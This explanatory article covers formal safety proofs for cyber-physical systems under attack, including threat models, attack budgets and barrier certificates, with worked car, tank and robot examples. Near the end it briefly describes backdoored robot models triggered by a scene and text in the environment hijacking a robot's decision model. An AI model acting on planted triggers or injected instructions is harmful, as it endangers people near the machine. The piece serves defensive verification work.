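# Formal verification of cyber-physical systems against attacks on their controllers

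## What a control system is and what a safety proof about it says

A cyber-physical system is a physical system controlled by software, such as a car, a drone, a factory robot or a water plant. Formally verifying such a system means proving mathematically, rather than by testing, that it never does certain harmful things. Attacks make this harder because the proof must show that the system stays safe even when an attacker has taken over a sensor, a motor or part of the control software.

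The software works in a loop. In a car driving straight towards an obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), for example, sensors measure the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. Every 0.1 s the controller (the software and the computer it runs on) reads these measurements and commands the car to accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². The motor and brakes, called actuators, carry out the command. The moving car is the plant, meaning the physical process under control, and differential equations describe how fast each of its quantities changes. The sensors then measure the new distance and speed, and the loop repeats. A water plant uses the same loop, with level gauges as sensors and pumps and valves as actuators.

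An attack on a controller interferes with this loop so that the plant receives commands its designers never intended. In 2000, a former engineer of the firm that had installed the sewerage controls of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, used stolen equipment to send radio commands to the pumping stations. The faults led to a spill of about 800,000 litres of raw sewage, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) describes a worm that set the top speed of motors to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,064 Hz, while it replayed recorded normal readings to the operators. Whether it wrecked the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant is less certain; the Institute for Science and International Security wrote only that the losses "could have resulted" from it. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers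 Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in 2026 Iranian-affiliated attackers loaded an altered program onto an industrial controller at an American site, where the added logic overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines continuous motion with discrete software steps. For example, the water in a tank rises smoothly, while the pump that fills it switches from off to on. The safe set is the set of states in which no harm occurs, and a system is safe if it never leaves that set. For the car, the safe set is every state in which the distance to the obstacle is greater than zero. An invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true through every step of the system. A formal proof is a derivation in which each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it.

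### Why passing tests is not enough

Suppose an attacker could send the car only its two ordinary commands, one every 0.1 s. A minute holds 600 commands, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible one-minute attacks, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Most real actuators accept a continuous range of values, which makes the number of attacks infinite. A single failed test proves that a design is unsafe, but a thousand passed tests don't show that the untried attacks would fail, and an attacker can search for one that succeeds.

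Researchers have often simplified the problem by assuming that the attacker uses a particular tactic. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, lists the usual ones: the attacker multiplies the true command by a constant, adds a constant to it, delays it, or replaces it with random values. Withstanding all of these doesn't show that a defence would withstand other tactics. As a warning, the paper cites the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2. Cryptographers had proved its key handshake secure, but their model left out the installation of the key, and a later attack exploited that step. A proof can therefore fail in the same way as a test programme if its model of the attacker is too narrow. But a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, which a finite set of tests cannot. For example, a schoolbook proof about even numbers covers them all by writing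 2n instead of trying each number.

Testing a control system can take too long even when nobody is attacking it. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) cites a 2016 estimate by Kalra and colleagues that a self-driving fleet would need hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to establish its reliability by driving alone. That would take tens or hundreds of years.

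### The car as a program

Proving anything about the car requires a formal description of it. Xiang and colleagues use an example that goes back to the computer scientist André Platzer. It is written as a hybrid program, in a small programming language with differential equations built in. At this stage there is no attacker, the controller works as designed, and its sensors are exact. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed towards it, a the current acceleration, and t a clock that measures the time since the last control decision. The constants are A = 2 m/s² for accelerating, B = 5 m/s² for braking and ε = 0.1 s for the longest time between decisions. The letter ψ (psi) stands for the condition under which the controller may accelerate.

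```
(
  ( (?ψ ; a := A)  ∪  a := −B ) ;
  t := 0 ;
  { d′ = −v,  v′ = a,  t′ = 1   &   v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
)*
```

| Symbol | Read aloud | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| ?ψ | "check that ψ holds, or drop this run" | is there room to accelerate? |
| ; | "and then" | first decide, then move |
| := | "becomes" | the acceleration becomes A |
| ∪ | "or" | accelerate or brake |
| ′ | "changes at the rate" | distance changes at the rate −v |
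| & | "only as long as" | the car is not reversing and the clock is within 0.1 s |
| ∧ | "and" | both of these limits apply |
| * | "repeat any number of times" | decide, move, decide, move |

Put together: repeat (choose to accelerate, if ψ allows it, or to brake; then let physics run for at most 0.1 s).

The program deliberately leaves two things open. The first is which command the controller picks when both are allowed. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, explains that a real controller might weigh the speed limit, the gear and the comfort of the passengers, and that a model that permits either choice can ignore all of these. A proof about the model then holds however the controller chooses, provided it does not accelerate when ψ is false. The second is how long physics runs, up to the limit of 0.1 s. Since a run may end at any instant, a statement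 about the end of every run also covers every instant along the way. A car that passes through the obstacle between two decisions therefore does not count as safe, even if it is clear of the obstacle at the next decision.

### When the car may accelerate

Braking at B from speed v takes v/B seconds and covers v²/(2B) metres. From 20 m/s that is 4 s and 40 m. The car can therefore still stop in time exactly when d > v²/(2B), or, with the fraction cleared, when

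2Bd > v².

It would be a mistake to use this as the rule for accelerating. The controller commits itself for up to ε seconds, and during that time the car both comes closer and gets faster. In ε seconds of acceleration it travels vε + Aε²/2 metres and reaches the speed v + Aε, from which it must still be able to brake. The distance has to cover both stretches:

d > vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2B).

Multiply by 2B and expand the square. The right-hand side becomes 2Bvε + ABε² + v² + 2Avε + A²ε², and collecting the terms gives the condition ψ:

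2Bd > v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε).

At 20 m/s, the car travels 2.01 m during the 0.1 s of acceleration and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 40.804 m to brake to a stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 42.814 m away, which is 2.814 m more than it would need if it braked immediately.

From 42.90 m, the car can accelerate for one interval, brake, and stop with 8.6 cm to spare. From 42.80 m, only 10 cm closer, the same manoeuvre ends in a collision at about 0.4 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. Tests at 43 m and 45 m would not have revealed the problem.

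### Why "the car can still stop" is an invariant

The obvious candidate for an invariant is the safety condition itself, d > 0. It fails. A car one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s is in the safe set at that moment, and no command will keep it there. The proof needs a stronger condition, one that rules out states that are safe now but already lost, and 2Bd > v² does so. Platzer's rule for loops then asks for three checks:

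1. The condition holds at the start.
2. If it holds before one pass through the loop, it holds after that pass.
3. Wherever it holds, the system is safe.

The start needs no proof because the model assumes the car begins at a distance from which it can stop. For the third check, v² is never negative, so 2Bd > v² implies that 2Bd is positive. Since B is positive, d must be positive too.

The work is in the second check, and it splits along the controller's choice. Suppose the car brakes. Look at the margin 2Bd − v², which has to stay above zero. Distance changes at the rate −v and speed at the rate −B, so the margin changes at the rate 2B(−v) − 2v(−B), which is zero. Under full braking the margin does not move at all, and if it was positive before, it is positive after. This argument never solves the equations of motion; it only compares rates of change. (Barrier certificates, a method for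 systems under attack, rest on a similar test of how a function of the state changes as the system moves.)

Suppose instead that the car accelerates for some time s between 0 and ε. The same algebra as before shows that it can still stop after that time if 2Bd > v² + (A + B)(As² + 2vs), where d and v are the values at the moment of decision. The right-hand side grows with s, so the condition is strictest at s = ε, where it becomes ψ, which the controller checked before accelerating. The stopping condition therefore holds in both cases.

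ψ itself is not an invariant. The car that accelerated from 42.90 m is now 40.89 m away at 20.2 m/s, and it would need 43.65 m to accelerate again. The test therefore fails, the run that would have accelerated is discarded, and braking is the only option left. The design requires only that braking still be enough after every decision.

### What the prover checks

Differential dynamic logic is the logic in which Platzer states and proves such claims. Its central expression puts a hybrid program in square brackets in front of a condition. The box formula [α]P means that after every run of the program α, the condition P holds. A companion with angle brackets, ⟨α⟩P, means that P holds after at least one run, which suits claims that a system can reach a goal. With ctrl for the decision and plant for the motion, the claim about the car is

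A ≥ 0 ∧ B ≥ 0 ∧ 2Bd > v² → [(ctrl ; plant)*] d > 0.

This means that if the car can initially stop before the obstacle, it will not have reached the obstacle after any run, regardless of the run's length or the permitted choices made during it. A, B and ε have no fixed values in the proof, so a single proof covers both a lorry with weak brakes and a sports car.

KeYmaera X, the theorem prover for this logic, breaks the formula down by fixed rules until no program is left in it, rather than simulating sample runs of the car. A claim about "accelerate or brake" becomes two claims, both of which must hold. A claim about "first this, then that" becomes a claim that, after the first part runs, the claim about the second part holds. After a test ?ψ, the rest of the proof may assume ψ. For a simple differential equation, the prover can substitute the solution at every possible time. For harder ones,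 it compares rates of change, as in the braking case. Proving a claim about the loop requires the invariant, which a person supplies or a search procedure finds.

The remaining statements are about real numbers, such as the inequality in s above. Such statements are decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that can always determine whether they are true or false, but the computation required can grow doubly exponentially as "for all" and "there exists" alternate. In practice, large proofs often stall at this step. KeYmaera X uses outside programs, Mathematica or Z3, to carry it out. Platzer reports that KeYmaera X's own soundness-critical core, the part where an error could allow a false theorem to be proved, has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. The invariant search and the user interface are outside that core, so a fault in them can prevent a proof from being completed but cannot produce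 a wrong one.

If a program has no runs, any condition holds "after every run" of it. An engineer who writes a test that can never pass will therefore get a proof of safety for a system that does nothing. The car model avoids this problem because its brake command has no test.

The larger limit is that the theorem applies only to the model. Platzer gives the example of renaming a proved model of a bouncing ball car.kyx and proving it again, which makes no car safer. The car model can also fail to match a real car, though less obviously. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the engineer entered 5. Stopping from 20 m/s now takes 50 m. The controller still permits acceleration at 43 m from the obstacle, and even if it brakes at the next decision, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The theorem remains true for every value of B, but the controller was using the wrong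 value. The model also uses one variable, d, for both the true distance and the distance the controller reads, so it cannot represent a false reading until someone adds a separate variable for the sensor.

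## Writing down what the attacker controls and what is to be proved

To model false readings, Xiang and colleagues write dₚ for the car's true distance (p for physical) and dₛ for the distance the controller reads (s for sensed), and split the speed likewise into vₚ and vₛ. The equations of motion act on dₚ and vₚ, while the test ψ uses dₛ and vₛ. When the sensors work, every decision begins with dₛ := dₚ and vₛ := vₚ, so the car behaves as it did before the split.

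An attack is then a change to particular lines of the program. To know which lines change and how, a designer needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can read, change and know, and what the proof assumes can be trusted. Writing a threat model takes five steps.

1. List every component that a measurement or a command depends on. For the car these are the distance sensor, the speed sensor, the controller's code, its clock, the link to the actuators, the motor and the brakes.
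2. Mark the components that the attacker has captured.
3. State how strongly the attacker can misuse each one, when the misuse can begin and how long it can last.
4. State what the attacker knows, such as the design of the controller or the current sensor readings.
5. List everything that remains. The proof trusts all of it.

It is easy to leave items off the last list, such as the clock. The clock belongs there because the rule for accelerating assumes that the controller makes a decision at least every 0.1 s. Suppose an attacker can't alter any reading or command but can keep the processor busy, so that one decision comes 0.5 s after the previous one. The car is 43 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the controller correctly allows it to accelerate. Half a second later the car is 32.75 m away at 21 m/s, needs 44.1 m to stop, and hits the obstacle at nearly 11 m/s.

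### How each capture changes the program

In a hybrid program, x := * means "x becomes any number". A test after this assignment restricts the number to stated limits.

| The attacker holds | Line without an attack | Line under attack |
|---|---|---|
| the speed sensor | vₛ := vₚ | vₛ := * |
| the distance sensor, with errors of at most o | dₛ := dₚ | dₛ := * ; ?(dₚ − o ≤ dₛ ≤ dₚ + o) |
| the acceleration command | (?ψ ; a := A) ∪ a := −B | a := * ; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A) |
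| the controller's code | every line the code runs | every variable the code writes becomes any number, with each command inside its actuator's limits |

A box formula is true only if its postcondition holds after every run of the program, so a proof about the altered program covers every value the attacker could pick at every decision. The differential equations are unchanged because the attacker can affect the plant only through control commands.

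For the car, capturing the command has the same effect as capturing the code, because the code has only one output. In a plant with ten pumps, capturing a command gives the attacker control of one pump, whereas capturing the code gives control of every pump the code runs, as well as the code's stored values and the alarms it sends to the operators.

Capturing the speed sensor is enough to make the car unsafe. If the attacker reports a speed of zero, ψ reduces to 2Bd > (A + B)Aε², and the controller may keep accelerating until the obstacle is 1.4 cm away. The second row of the table describes a weaker attacker, following *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024), which limits how far each reading can be from the true value. If the attacker can add at most 1 m to the distance, the controller may accelerate from 41.82 m instead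 of 42.82 m, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. Requiring one more metre before accelerating fixes this, but no such margin helps if the attacker can report any value.

Control engineers usually write the same attacks as sums. *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa, 2017) defines the attacked reading as the true reading plus an error δ, and the attacked command as the controller's command plus another δ. If δ can take any value at every step, so can the sum, and the two notations describe the same attacker.

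The limits on a captured command must be physical limits of the machinery that the attacker cannot change, such as the most torque the motor can produce. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, describes attackers who take over a motor's low-level controller and disable the speed and torque limits stored there. If the 2 m/s² limit in the car's model is a setting in the motor's firmware, an attacker who controls the firmware can exceed it, and the proof does not cover those attacks.

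### Why a proof against known tactics falls short

Let u(t) be the command that the controller sends at time t and a(t) the command that reaches the actuator. Castellanos and colleagues write a scaling attack as a(t) = αu(t), a bias attack as a(t) = u(t) + b, and a delay attack as a(t) = u(t − τ). Replay, which the Stuxnet worm used, falsifies sensor readings instead of commands. Each formula leaves the attacker only a few choices, so a proof has few cases to cover.

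Suppose a designer allows for commands scaled down to 80%, a bias of up to 1 m/s² and a delay of up to 0.5 s. The designer correctly proves that the car stops in time under each of these alone if the controller commands full braking at 20 m/s, 55 m from the obstacle. Scaling or bias leaves 4 m/s² of braking, which stops the car in 50 m. Delay lets the car accelerate for another half second, and it then stops within 54.35 m of where the controller gave the command. But an attacker who both delays and scales the command increases this distance to 65.4 m. An attacker who discards the command and keeps sending 2 m/s² drives the car into the obstacle after 2.45 s at 24.9 m/s, and giving the command earlier would only postpone the collision.

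A proof against arbitrary signals lets a(t) be any function of time within the actuator's limits. Scaling, bias, delay and any mixture of them produce such functions, so one proof covers them all.

*A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (Lanotte, Merro and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a single tactic can miss. It uses a process calculus, a small formal language for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Time advances in numbered slots. An attack is another program that runs beside the system and can read a device, drop a command or forge a value.

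The example is an engine that starts at 0 degrees. Its temperature changes by 1 degree per time slot, give or take 0.4, rising when the coolant is off and falling when it is on. When the thermometer reads above 10, the controller turns the coolant on for five slots. The engine becomes unsafe if it stays above 9.9 degrees for too many slots in a row, and it halts if its temperature leaves the range from 0 to 50.

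One attack drops the "coolant on" command in a single slot. In slots 1 to 8 this has no effect, because the engine can't yet be hot enough for the controller to send the command. If the attack drops the command in slot 9 or later, the engine keeps heating, because the controller sends the command only once. The engine can be unsafe four slots later, and it eventually halts.

Lanotte and colleagues then let an attacker send any command to the same device, again for one slot. In their simulations, this attacker could turn the coolant on while the engine was cold, push the temperature below 0 and halt the engine within three slots. The alarm did not go off because it checked only for high temperatures. An engineer who studied only the previous attack would wrongly conclude that the coolant needs no protection in the first eight slots.

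They call this second attacker the top attacker of its class, where a class fixes which devices an attacker may access, in what way and in which slots. The top attacker may take any permitted action at each permitted moment. A system tolerates an attacker if any sequence of events that an observer could see under attack could also have occurred without the attack. They prove that a system which tolerates the top attacker also tolerates every other attacker in the class and every attacker with less access. A system that does not tolerate the top attacker may still tolerate a particular weaker one.

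The strongest attacker does not need to read the sensors, because it can already forge every possible value. More generally, the attacker's knowledge does not affect a claim about all signals, because a proof that no signal causes harm also covers the signal a perfectly informed attacker would choose. The attacker's knowledge does matter when a claim involves probabilities.

Xiang and colleagues, in their 2024 work on bounded attacks, argue that arbitrary readings are too strong a threat model when an intrusion detector monitors the system, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep the errors small. This is reasonable, but it adds the detector to the trusted components. It also assumes that the attacker wants to avoid detection. Someone who wants to crash the car needs about two seconds, and may not care if an alarm goes off afterwards.

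### How many devices, how much and how long

No controller can keep the plant safe if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator, so a useful threat model has to limit what the attacker controls. The simplest limit is on the number of devices. Castellanos and colleagues prove that their redesigned water plant is safe if the attacker controls any one actuator, and show that it is unsafe if the attacker controls two.

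Xiang and colleagues likewise give the car three speed sensors and use a vote among their readings, which works as long as the attacker controls at most one sensor. Limiting the number of devices an attacker can control makes sense only if compromising one doesn't help compromise the next. Three identical sensors with the same flaw may all be vulnerable to the same attack, so it helps if they measure speed by different means. The threat model should also state whether the attacker must stay with one device or can switch between them. Each vote ignores earlier readings, so voting would still work if the attacker switched sensors, but a controller that uses old readings might not.

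A second kind of limit is a total attack budget. The bound on sensor errors above applies to each reading separately, and the attacker can use it in full at every decision for ever. A budget limits the sum instead. If the controller sends the commands u₀, u₁, u₂, … and the actuator receives a₀, a₁, a₂, …, a budget W means

|a₀ − u₀|ε + |a₁ − u₁|ε + |a₂ − u₂|ε + … ≤ W.

To put this into the program, the designer adds a variable for the remaining budget, subtracts from it at every step, and adds a test that discards any run that exceeds the budget. For the car, W is the total speed that the attacker can add to what the controller intended.

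Suppose the attacker's budget W is 4.2 m/s. When the controller commands braking at 5 m/s², the attacker can replace the command with acceleration at 2 m/s². This uses 0.7 m/s of the budget per interval and exhausts it after 0.6 s. The attack increases the stopping distance from 40 m to 57.3 m at 20 m/s, but only from 2.5 m to 7.2 m at 5 m/s. The same budget adds almost four times as much distance at the higher speed, so a proof has to cover an attacker who saves it for the worst moment. The designer must also be able to name something that enforces the budget, because otherwise the proof assumes a limit without justification.

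Duration is the third limit. Let the attacker hold the acceleration command for T seconds, after which full braking returns. From 20 m/s the car then needs 40 + 28T + 1.4T² metres. If it starts 60 m away, it survives a capture of 0.6 s and not one of 0.7 s. (Designs that win back a captured controller in time rely on a calculation of this kind.)

The attack classes of Lanotte and colleagues are most precise about timing. For each action on each device, a class gives the set of time slots in which the attacker may perform it. One class might let the attacker forge thermometer readings in slots 1 to 9 and do nothing else. In another of their attacks on the engine, the attacker subtracts 4 degrees from every reading for the first n slots. This is harmless up to n = 8. At n = 9, the coolant can come on one slot late, and the engine may be unsafe in slots 14 and 15 without setting off the alarm.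 For n ≥ 10, the dangerous period runs from slot 14 to slot n + 11.

With n = 9, the attack ends five slots before the harm begins. A proof that the engine stays safe during the attack would be correct, but the engine would still overheat afterward. The attack and the safety claim therefore need separate start and end times.

### Ranking attackers by what they can reach

A designer who can protect only some of the components needs to know which would be most dangerous under an attacker's control. Rothstein Morris and colleagues rank attackers by k-controllability, the number of different values that each attacker can force on the measured physical quantities after k control cycles. An attacker with a k-controllability greater than one has some influence over the process.

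They apply it to two water tanks that drain constantly and share one hose. The controller checks tank 1 first and fills it if its level reads low. Otherwise it fills tank 2 if that one reads low, and if neither does, it closes the hose. Given enough cycles, the attackers can reach these levels:

| The attacker holds | Tank 1 | Tank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the command to the hose | empty to full | empty to full |
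| the level sensor of tank 2 | normal range | empty to full |
| the level sensor of tank 1 | empty to full | empty to normal maximum |

The two sensors do the same job, but an attack on tank 1's sensor is more dangerous because of the order of two lines in the controller. An attacker who reports that tank 1 is empty keeps the hose there permanently, and tank 2 runs dry even though its own sensor works.

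Rothstein Morris and colleagues also record which critical states (a full or an empty tank) each attacker can reach, because the number of reachable values doesn't measure harm by itself. An attacker who can set a tank to a thousand levels within its normal range is less dangerous than one who can only empty it.

They then change the controller so that it alternates between the tanks when both read low. They argue informally that an attacker on tank 1's sensor can no longer empty tank 2, whose level would fall below its usual minimum by at most one cycle's outflow. This depends on the flow rates. Under the attack, tank 2 gets the hose every other cycle, so over two cycles it gains one cycle's inflow and loses two cycles' outflow. The example assumes only that the inflow is at least the two tanks' combined outflow. If tank 1 loses 1 litre per cycle, tank 2 loses 3, and the hose supplies 4,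 then tank 2 loses 2 litres every two cycles, and the attacker still empties it. The claim should therefore include the condition that the inflow is at least twice tank 2's outflow, which is enough for the redesign to work.

### What there is to prove

After specifying what the attacker controls, the designer still has to choose what to prove. "Secure against attacks on the speed sensor" could mean any of the following.

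| Claim | What it states | What follows from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform safety | No attack signal in the stated set takes the system out of the safe set | Safety whatever the tactic | Whether the system still does its job |
| Robustness of safety | If the system is safe without the attack, it is safe under it | Safety under attack, once someone has proved ordinary safety | Whether the system is safe at all |
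| Untouched critical state | Under attack, the chosen variables behave only in ways they could have behaved anyway | Safety conditions on those variables carry over | Every variable not chosen |
| Bounded loss of safety | The attack reduces the margin to danger by at most a stated amount | A way to compare designs | Whether enough margin is left, unless the original margin is known |
| Safety for a limited time | No harm occurs before a stated time | A deadline for detection and recovery | Everything after the deadline |
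| Bounded probability of violation | Harm within a stated period has at most probability p | A figure for a risk assessment | Repeated attempts, and errors in the assumed probabilities |

Uniform safety is the most direct of these. For the car, it is the earlier claim with the attacked controller in place of the original: if 2Bdₚ > vₚ² at the start, then [(attacked ctrl ; plant)*] dₚ > 0. Barrier certificates are one way to prove it. A car that never moves also satisfies it, so designers usually need to show separately that the system remains useful.

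Xiang and colleagues define robustness of safety to mean that if the original system is safe, the attacked system is also safe. The term is easy to misread, because a car that crashes without any attacker automatically meets this definition. The definition is still useful, since it lets a team prove that a compromised sensor would not make a safe car unsafe, even when current methods cannot prove that the whole car is safe.

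Untouched critical state is a stricter property than robustness of safety. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a car whose cabin thermometer has been captured. Whatever the thermometer reports, the car's speed should change only in ways that were possible without the attack. If the variables chosen as critical include all those in the starting condition and the safety condition, untouched critical state implies robustness of safety. The reverse doesn't hold, because an attack can change how a car drives without making it unsafe. Proofs of both properties compare the system under attack with the system without the attack.

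Xiang and colleagues measure loss of safety in a cooling system whose temperature must not exceed 105 degrees. Without an attack it reaches at most 101, a margin of 4 degrees. An attacker who can shift the thermometer reading by 0.3 degrees raises the peak to 101.3 and cuts the margin to 3.7. Robustness is the ratio of the two margins, 3.7/4 = 0.925. A second measure is the distance between the permitted starting temperatures and the nearest starting temperature from which the system could become unsafe. This distance is 5 degrees with or without the attack, so the second ratio is 1. The attack therefore reduces safety by 7.5% on the first measure and not at all on the second, so a claim of "no loss" should name the measure. A ratio also doesn't show how large the margin is, and a system that keeps 92.5% of a margin of a hundredth of a degree would score the same 0.925 with almost no margin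 left.

Safety for a limited time is the natural way to state results such as "the engine is unaffected until slot 13". Such a result is useful if someone can act before the deadline, but otherwise it only tells us when the accident would happen.

A bound on probability needs the most assumptions. Lanotte and colleagues estimated probabilities for the engine with UPPAAL SMC, a tool that runs a model many times with random disturbances and counts the outcomes. When the attacker drops the coolant command in one slot chosen in advance, the probability that the engine is unsafe four slots later is about 9.5%. This figure is low mainly because the controller sends that command in the chosen slot only about 9.6% of the time. An attacker who can see the command coming and wait for it isn't limited by that frequency, so the threat model needs to include what the attacker knows.

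The 9.5% is also an estimate for one attack, whereas a bound would have to hold for the attacker's best available strategy. Attackers can try again, and ten independent attempts at 9.5% each have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Where attacks enter present robots

A modern robot has many more components than the car, and Feng and colleagues sort them into four layers. The lowest holds the sensors, actuators and power supply. The second holds the system software, including the middleware that carries messages between the robot's programs. The third makes the decisions, increasingly with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The top layer holds the cloud services, the training data and the channel for software updates.

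The survey follows three attacks through these layers, and each corresponds to a different change in the equations. In one, an attacker fires laser pulses at a distance sensor, and the robot perceives an obstacle that isn't there and brakes hard. In the equations, this attack is a false sensor reading. It is harmless according to the car's safe set, since braking never brings the car into the obstacle ahead. But that safe set is too generous if another vehicle is following close behind, because hard braking could cause a rear-end collision.

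In another attack, a program without credentials joins the middleware and sends the motors a false speed command. Even flawless decision software can't prevent this, because the command never passes through it. The threat model therefore needs a free signal for every actuator that receives commands over the middleware.

In the third attack, someone adds a poisoned example to the training data. Training turns it into a hidden rule inside the model, which has no effect until the robot encounters a certain scene. A proof has to treat the model as code the attacker controls, and the safest assumption is that its output can be arbitrary at every step. The model may pass every test before deployment, and the date of the intrusion doesn't predict when the harm will start.

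Some entry points are hard to place on a list of components. A robot that reads text in its surroundings may treat a poster as an instruction. Its camera records the scene accurately and its code runs as written, so no component on the list has been compromised in the usual sense, but the attacker still controls the input to the decision model. Unless the designer can show which instructions the model will refuse, the model's output counts as a free signal.

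### Two common errors

The first mistake is to trust the most exposed component. The analysis of the two tanks assumes that the attacker never alters the control logic, and Rothstein Morris and colleagues name Stuxnet as a case outside its scope. The altered controller program in the FBI's 2026 report also falls outside it. A proof that assumes the attacker can falsify readings but not change the code does not apply to a plant whose controller accepts new programs over the network.

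Designers can make the same mistake with safety equipment, because they tend to assume it will work when everything else fails. Feng and colleagues point out that emergency stops that depend on software or a wireless link can also be attacked. A simple check is to rank the components by how easily an outsider can reach them and compare that ranking with the list of trusted parts. If the list includes the radio but excludes a sensor bolted inside the engine, the designer probably chose that assumption because it made the proof easy.

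The other error is to leave the attacker's timing unstated. A model that advances in fixed steps of 0.1 s limits the attacker to ten actions a second, but someone who controls the motor's electronics can act between steps. The car's program avoids this by letting physics run for any time up to 0.1 s before the next choice.

Even an exact duration can be ambiguous. "The attacker holds the command for at most 0.6 s" may mean that the attacker gets one capture of up to 0.6 s, several captures totaling at most 0.6 s, or repeated captures of up to 0.6 s each. After one 0.6 s capture, the car 60 m from the obstacle still stops 2.7 m short of it. If the brakes then work for 1 s and another 0.6 s capture follows, the car hits the obstacle at nearly 11 m/s.

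## Proving safety under arbitrary actuator commands with barrier certificates

A barrier certificate can prove uniform safety. It is a function B of the system's state that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every permitted starting state, and cannot rise above zero as the system runs. (This B is unrelated to the car's braking B.) For a car that brakes at a constant 5 m/s², one such function is v² − 10d, which is the earlier stopping margin with its sign reversed.

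### The conditions without an attacker

Let K be the set of states in which B is zero or negative. K contains every permitted starting state and no unsafe one, so the system is safe if it can never leave K. A hybrid system can move by flowing, when its physical quantities change continuously, or by jumping, when the software switches something. Castellanos and colleagues therefore set three conditions:

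1. In a thin strip just outside K, wherever the system can flow, B does not increase: dB/dt ≤ 0.
2. A jump that starts in K ends with B ≤ 0.
3. A jump that starts in K ends in a state from which the model allows a further flow or jump.

As in the braking proof, dB/dt follows directly from the equations of motion.

The first condition covers a strip outside K because checking only the edge can miss trajectories that leave K. For example, suppose x changes at the rate x^(1/3) and B = x. The rate is zero at x = 0, so the edge passes the check. But x = (2t/3)^(3/2) also satisfies the equation, and it starts at 0 and grows, so it leaves K. Checking the strip catches this because the rate is positive where x is slightly positive, so the condition fails there.

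The paper's example with both continuous change and jumps is a thermostat. Suppose it should keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees, and the room would settle at 10 degrees with the heater off and 30 with it on. Let z be the temperature and B = (z − 18)(z − 22), which is negative between the limits and positive outside them. B falls just above 22, where the heater is off and the room cools, and just below 18, where the heater is on and the room warms. Switching the heater doesn't immediately change the temperature, so a jump leaves B unchanged. The room therefore stays between 18 and 22 degrees.

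### The conditions for every attack signal

An attacker who controls the heater can leave it on when the room is just above 22 degrees. The room then keeps warming, so B rises and the first condition fails.

Castellanos and colleagues prove safety under attack by adding the attacker's command u to the equations and requiring the same three conditions to hold for every value u can take. By their theorem, a system that meets these conditions is uniformly safe.

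This lets us check single command values instead of whole signals. To flow out of K, the system would have to cross the strip while B rose from zero to a positive number. But B can't rise in the strip, because dB/dt ≤ 0 there whatever value the attacker's command has at each instant. A jump can't take the system out of K either, because the jump condition also holds for every value. Both arguments hold regardless of the order in which the attacker sends the commands.

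The published proof instead fixes one signal, treats time as an extra state variable, and applies the theorem for systems without attacks. That theorem assumes that the rates of change are continuous, but they are not when the attacker sends a square wave, which is one of the paper's examples. The direct argument still works in that case because B remains continuous even when its rate of change jumps.

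No certificate exists for the attacked thermostat, or for the car if the attacker controls its acceleration, because in both cases the controller has no other command to respond with.

### A robot that the attacker can steer

The paper's first system to pass the test is a small robot that an operator controls by radio. The operator is at the origin and the signal reaches one unit of distance, so the safe set is the disc x² + y² ≤ 1. The robot moves at speed v along its heading θ, and the attacker controls the turning rate u, which can be any number at any time:

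x′ = v cos θ,  y′ = v sin θ,  θ′ = u.

Let p = x cos θ + y sin θ, the component of the robot's position along its heading. It is positive when the robot faces away from the operator and negative when it faces towards the operator. The safe design sets v = −p, so the robot reverses when it faces outward and drives forward when it faces inward. With B = x² + y² − 1,

dB/dt = 2xx′ + 2yy′ = 2v(x cos θ + y sin θ) = 2vp = −2p².

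This is never positive, whatever the attacker does, and the model has no jumps to check. The robot stays in the disc.

dB/dt doesn't depend on the turning rate u because turning on the spot doesn't move the robot. Castellanos and colleagues use coordinates that turn with the robot, so u appears in their derivation and then cancels. If q = −x sin θ + y cos θ is the sideways component of the position, then p′ = uq + v, q′ = −up and B = p² + q² − 1. This gives dB/dt = 2p(uq + v) − 2q(up) = 2pv, as before.

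The paper contrasts this design with an earlier one that an attacker can defeat, but it prints the same formula, v = −p, for both. The derivation above shows that v = −p is safe, so the formula for the earlier design is probably a misprint of v = p. That formula is unsafe, and it fits the paper's description of the earlier design, which keeps the robot still when p = 0 and nobody attacks. With v = p, dB/dt becomes +2p². If the robot is half a unit from the operator and the attacker quickly turns it to face outward, its distance doubles in about 0.7 time units and it reaches the edge of the disc.

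The safe design is also very restrictive, because the robot can never move farther from the operator, even to do a task. The barrier conditions don't require this, since they only restrict B just outside the disc. A controller could choose the speed freely well inside the disc and switch smoothly to v = −p near the edge. The proof covers only attacks on the turning rate. An attacker who controlled the forward speed could drive the robot straight out of the disc, because the design never commands it to turn.

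### A water plant with three tanks

The paper's main case is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), an operating plant that many security researchers use for experiments. The model covers three of the plant's six stages. Each has a tank, a motor valve that feeds it, a pump that drains it, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that controls the valve and the pump. Water enters tank 1 through valve MV1. Pump P1 sends it through MV2 into tank 2, P2 sends it through MV3 into tank 3, and P3 pumps it out of tank 3.

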